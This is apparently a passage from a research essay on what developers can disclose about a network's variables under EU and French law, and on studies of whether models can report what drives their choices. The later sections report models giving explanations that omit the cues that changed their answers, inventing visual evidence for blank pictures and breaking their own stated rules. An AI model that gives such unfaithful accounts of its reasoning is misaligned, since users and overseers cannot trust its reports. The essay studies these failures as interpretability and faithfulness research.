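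The same annex requires a description of the system's main design choices, including "the relevance of the different parameters". It doesn't define "parameters", but the Act's definition of training data refers to "learnable parameters". If the word refers to those in the annex too, the developer of a network with millions of them can say little of use about each one. If it refers to the variables that affect the output, the developer can report the measured effects of the ones they have tested, but can't give a complete list. The annex doesn't require a percentage for each variable, and since the phrase appears among the design specifications, a general account of what the developer built in may be enough.

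These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

French law comes closer to requiring agencies to disclose "in what proportion" each variable counts. Under a 2017 decree, when a public agency bases a decision about a person on an algorithm, that person can ask for the "processing parameters" and, where applicable, their weighting in the case. Here a parameter is a criterion such as income or family size. An agency that awards points for each criterion can disclose the weighting by listing the points.

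An image network has no such list. Suppose a tax office used an image network to find undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs. The office could report how much the score for "pool" fell when it covered the blue rectangle, the paving around it or the shadow at its edge. Those numbers would be accurate, but another measure of importance would give different ones, and the decree doesn't specify which to use. The words "where applicable" may also allow the office to argue that the network has no weighting to disclose.

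France's Constitutional Council added a stricter condition in 2018. An agency must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to their case. It also can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that may revise its own rules without the agency's control. A finished network with fixed parameters can satisfy the second requirement, but it is much more doubtful that a few covering tests count as a detailed explanation.

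The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information" about the logic of certain automated decisions, a phrase that Mei and colleagues criticise as vague. The EU Court of Justice clarified it in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. It suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

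A company can probably meet this demand if its image network makes such a decision from somebody's photograph. The company can alter the photograph, run the network again and report what changed, without understanding the network's individual neurons. It would have to check that the edit changed only the property named in the explanation, and an explanation based on one or two edits could leave out the variable that mattered most.

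A record of the training data can satisfy only one of these demands by itself, the AI Act's requirement for datasheets. The French rule and the Court's judgment concern how a system treated a particular person, so meeting them requires testing the finished system. Song and Shmatikov similarly argue that regulators should focus on how people apply models, because a list of what a model has learned may never be complete.

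### Predicting the variables before training

Correctly predicting a network's variables before training would be the strongest evidence that documentation reveals them. Rough predictions are already possible. Geirhos and colleagues expected their repainted version of ImageNet to make a network rely more on shape, and it did, but they had changed the data to produce that effect. Predicting what a network will use is harder when it trains on ordinary photographs, which contain many clues at once.

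A fair test would start with a new collection of labelled photographs. One team would study its complete documentation and write down which variables a network will use, and how much its scores will fall when someone alters each one. A second team would train perhaps 50 networks with different seeds and measure those effects. The predictions should come closer to the measurements than a guess that the new networks will behave like networks trained on other collections. The differences among the 50 networks would show how accurate any prediction from the images alone could be. None of the studies described here ran such a test.

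Developers could also choose the variables in advance instead of predicting them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models that have to build their output from a list of concepts fixed before training. Retraining changes the parameters but not the list. Developers of a similar image network could name its variables before training, but they would still have to measure how much each one counts and check that a variable named "face" responds to faces.

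## Whether the network can report its own variables

The claim that nobody can know which variables a network uses also covers the network itself. An ordinary image classifier can't report its variables, because it outputs only category scores. Training also doesn't encourage it to represent how much it relies on a variable such as faces, because doing so wouldn't lower the loss.

A second program can describe the classifier in words. Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, train one for classifiers that combine pictures with text. Because such a program is separate from the classifier, people have to check its descriptions as they would an outside investigator's.

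A model that answers in words will usually give a reasonable-sounding answer when asked what it relied on. To check whether that answer is accurate, researchers need to know from another source what the model relied on.

### Planted preferences

The clearest test used only text. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, set up 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two items of one kind. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The items differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. For each character, the researchers drew five random importances between −100 and 100. The character always chose the item with the higher value of

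value = i₁a₁ + i₂a₂ + i₃a₃ + i₄a₄ + i₅a₅

where the i's are the importances and the a's are the item's attributes, rescaled to a common range. A Macbeth with an importance of −60 for ceiling height prefers low ceilings.

The researchers trained two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never included the importances. Each model then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers used regression to infer its importances from those choices. In separate conversations, they gave the model ten more pairs of items per character and asked only how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

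In a second round, they trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlations.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted importances and those inferred from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Inferred and reported importances | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Inferred importances and the original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |

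A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the inferred importances. After training in self-report, they account for about 55%.

The test is fair because the importances are random. A model that reports preferring high ceilings may be right only because most people like them. But Macbeth is as likely to prefer low ones, so a model can't rely on common sense to guess his preferences, and the original models' reports were close to useless. The trained models couldn't have copied the importances from a text, because no text contained them. They also couldn't have worked them out by rereading their own choices, because the choices and the reports came from separate conversations.

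Plunkett and colleagues also tried 100 new characters for whom they had planted no preferences. Training in self-report raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This test matters more in practice, since nobody plants an ordinary model's preferences. But a model's common-sense expectations about a character such as Jean Valjean presumably shape both the cereal it chooses for him and its report, so the training may mainly have taught it to turn those expectations into numbers.

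Models without this training often give the wrong reason. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) used a task about choosing hospitals, with six attributes, and compared the attribute that models gave as their reason with the one inferred from their choices. Agreement was 64.4% for GPT-5-mini and 56.0% for Qwen3-14B. In a similar task about drugs, the researchers removed or equalised one attribute at a time. When the stated and inferred attributes differed, the inferred one more often had the larger effect.

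These tests were very different from asking an image network about its variables. The prompts named the attributes, so a model only had to rate a list, but with pictures the hard part is often thinking of the variable at all. The planted rule was also a simple sum, unlike the rule in a face detector that needs both the eyes and the mouth. And an accurate report doesn't prove that the model examines its own workings. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may have made the models give matching reports as a side effect.

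### Whether the choice and the report share a cause

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models, whose parameters are public. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, came to report the planted importances accurately. Its reports also lagged behind its choices. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the planted importances, while its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained it to report.

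Over the same period, the information about preferences moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that produce descriptions can use only what is stored early enough. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model that had reported poorly did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

They then made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the newly trained parameters contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. When they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other task, the accurate models needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts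 as the others to recover the same share of their behaviour.

In the accurate models, the choices and the reports have some causes in common, which is better evidence of self-knowledge than a high correlation alone. The method can't yet confirm self-knowledge in a particular model, because the scores of the two groups overlap. An accurate model with a low score might be right for an unrelated reason.

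Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a stricter standard in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They count a report as introspective only if it depends on internal states that nobody could work out from the input and comes from a representation *about* those states. They accept that Plunkett's team controlled well for guessing, but note that the reports may draw on stored self-knowledge instead of on monitoring the decision as it happens.

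Tests of such monitoring have given conflicting results, and a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for this kind of access mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the internal pattern for a concept to the activity of Anthropic's Claude models. The models could sometimes report that something was there and name it. Singh and colleagues ran a control in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported tampering in that case too, so they may detect only that something is unusual. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models whether someone had altered their computation, and none did better than chance, although the information was present inside them.

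Someone who only wants to know how much each variable counts can use a model's stored self-knowledge, if it is accurate. But if further training changes the model's choices before it changes the reports, as happened early on with the Qwen3 model, the reports will be wrong and nothing in them will show it.

### Cues that explanations leave out

Models have done worse when the questions were about pictures. A common test is to add a cue that changes the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it.

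*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested models on 100 questions about which of two outlined objects is closer to the camera. Some versions had a cue in the text, such as asterisks around one answer, and others had one in the picture, such as a thicker outline around one object. The researchers examined cases in which the model was right when the cue favoured the right answer and wrong when it favoured the wrong one. Most models almost never mentioned the cue. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, mentioned it more often, but less often when it was in the picture than when it was in the text.

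*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the colour of a polygon and explained its answer. The test used 50 pictures that the model had classified correctly, and added marks that pointed to a wrong answer. The model then gave that wrong answer for 44 of the pictures, and 40 of those 44 explanations didn't mention any marks. When a written hint pointed to the same wrong answer too, the model gave it 49 times, and only 6 of the explanations mentioned neither cue. But 35 of the 49 mentioned only the hint, so a reader wouldn't have learned about the marks, which were usually enough to change the answer by themselves.

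Asking a model to report the cues it used sometimes helps. On 40 of the pictures, Rahimiakbar and colleagues told the model to list its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. The number of wrong answers that didn't mention a cue fell from 6 to 0, though the model still followed the cues 39 times. It was still unreliable, but its answers were useful for finding its variables. Across 12 combinations of model and task, however, the request made such unexplained errors rarer in only four, more common in five and no different in three.

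An explanation may also mention a cue that had no effect. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, mentioned a cue in all 48 of its explanations but followed the cue in only 24. It may have mentioned some cues only to reject them, but the researchers didn't count those cases separately.

A model can even describe visual evidence when there is none. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced pictures with blank ones and tested nine open models on 9,000 combinations of model and question. In 28.1% of them, the blank picture registered inside the model and affected its output, but the model still made up an answer. Human reviewers judged that 80% of these responses gave no sign that the picture was blank. This fault was more common in the larger models of two families, but it was almost absent in Qwen3-VL, a newer generation of one of those families.

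### Testing the reason that a model gives

Planted cues reveal what a model leaves out of its explanation. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) tested the reasons a model does give. They asked five models for the most important visual feature behind each answer and had an image editor alter that feature. A language model then judged whether the new answer fitted the change. Across 120 examples, it judged that the answer fitted in 60% of cases for Llama 3.2 and 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

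Some of the explanations that failed may still have been correct. If a cello replaces a firefighter's hose but the helmet stays, "firefighter" is still a sensible answer, even though the hose may have counted too. The scores also depend on the language model that identifies the features and judges the answers. Gemini's combined score, which also requires the new explanation to reflect the change, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 when that model was replaced.

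In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models each film's poster and plot summary, then asked for its genres and which genres the model would have named from each input alone. They then tested the models on each input alone. The models' statements implied that neither input was enough by itself for 14.3% of films, but the test found this for 38%. The models also credited the summary alone for 48.8% of films, compared with 25.5% in the test.

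Javadov and colleagues report a much larger error for predictions. When they restored a missing input, the typical model changed its answer for 70.1% of films, but the typical rate of predicted change was below 10% in every task. The comparison is strict, because a predicted change counted only if the model gave a different answer, and a model can't determine the genres suggested by a poster it hasn't received. However, the models also had to report whether their input was sufficient, and they seldom marked it insufficient when their answer later changed.

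In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked models what share of an object's pixels must be a given colour for the object to count as that colour, then checked whether the models followed their own rules. The pictures were line drawings with between 0% and 100% of the object coloured in. For objects with a typical colour, GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases. In one case, its rule was 50% and it described an apple as mostly white, but it still answered "red".

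GPT-5-mini estimated the coloured share accurately when asked, so misjudging the picture can't explain why it departed from its stated rule. All five models followed their rules better for plain shapes, which have no typical colour. The stated rules left out the identity of the object, a variable that mattered.

### How well people do

Nemitz and colleagues gave the same task to 173 people. Those who stated a rule before seeing the pictures set the threshold at 60% on average, but began to name the colour at about 33%. Those who stated it afterwards gave 52%, but had begun to name the colour at about 26%. The researchers conclude that people follow their rules but overestimate how much of a drawing is coloured. They cite evidence that people overestimate such areas by 10% to 20%, which seems too little to explain gaps of 27 and 26 points. People were at least consistent across kinds of object.

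In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are mostly unaware of what causes their choices and make up plausible reasons afterwards. In some experiments, participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had no effect on their choices.

Others studied judgement with regression, the method Plunkett's team later used on language models. Edwards (1971), in *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing*, introduced a long review of such work by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. Comparing the importance people give each attribute with the importance inferred by regression is fair only if the regression describes how they choose. Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), object that studies from the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes.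 In their experiments, only 40% of people did, and the rest took shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute.

Morris and colleagues had each participant make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much each attribute had counted. They also inferred how much each had counted from the choices, using models that allowed for shortcuts. The average correlation between the reported and inferred values was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

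Morris and colleagues also paid other people to infer from a participant's choices how much each variable counted. These observers did worse than the participants, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The researchers conclude that people have some information about their own choices that an observer lacks.

GPT-4o's 0.74 after training is close to the human results for homes. The comparison is loose because the human figures are averages over individuals, while the model's figure pools all the characters, and the people had no training in self-report. Both tests involved attributes that people can list, but Morris and colleagues mention the early stages of vision as an example of processing that people can't report at all. Someone who recognises a friend probably can't say how much the nose counted, so a network that failed to report such things would be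 no different from people in that respect.

### A test with pictures

In none of these studies did researchers plant importances for choices between pictures and then ask the model to report them. They could do so by adapting Plunkett's design:

1. Generate pictures of rooms that vary independently in five ways, such as the colour of the walls, the texture of the sofa, the shape of the window, the brightness, and whether a painting on the wall shows a face.
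2. Draw random importances for the five, and train a model to choose between pairs of rooms accordingly. No text in the training should name any of the five.
3. Infer the importances from new choices, and confirm them by altering one property at a time.
4. In separate conversations, ask the model what its choices depend on. Only after that, ask it to rate a list that includes properties with no effect.
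5. Put the same questions to the original model, and to a second model that receives the first one's choices as an observer.

The open-ended question in step 4 matters most, because it doesn't reveal the variables. Some versions should use a rule in which two properties count only together, and others should use a texture that has no common name. Researchers could also alter the internal state that drives the choices and see whether the report changes with it.

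Parts of this already exist. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) repeatedly edits pictures to find out what influences image models' choices, and this method would extend step 3 to ordinary photographs. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes 130 vision models built to depend on known visual attributes. These models could be used to check any method of reporting, including a second program that describes a classifier from outside.

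If the trained model named the painted face when the face had high importance, left it out when the face had none, and did better than the observer, it would be reporting a variable that was not in any label. If it failed, the researchers would still know the importances from their measurements in step 3.
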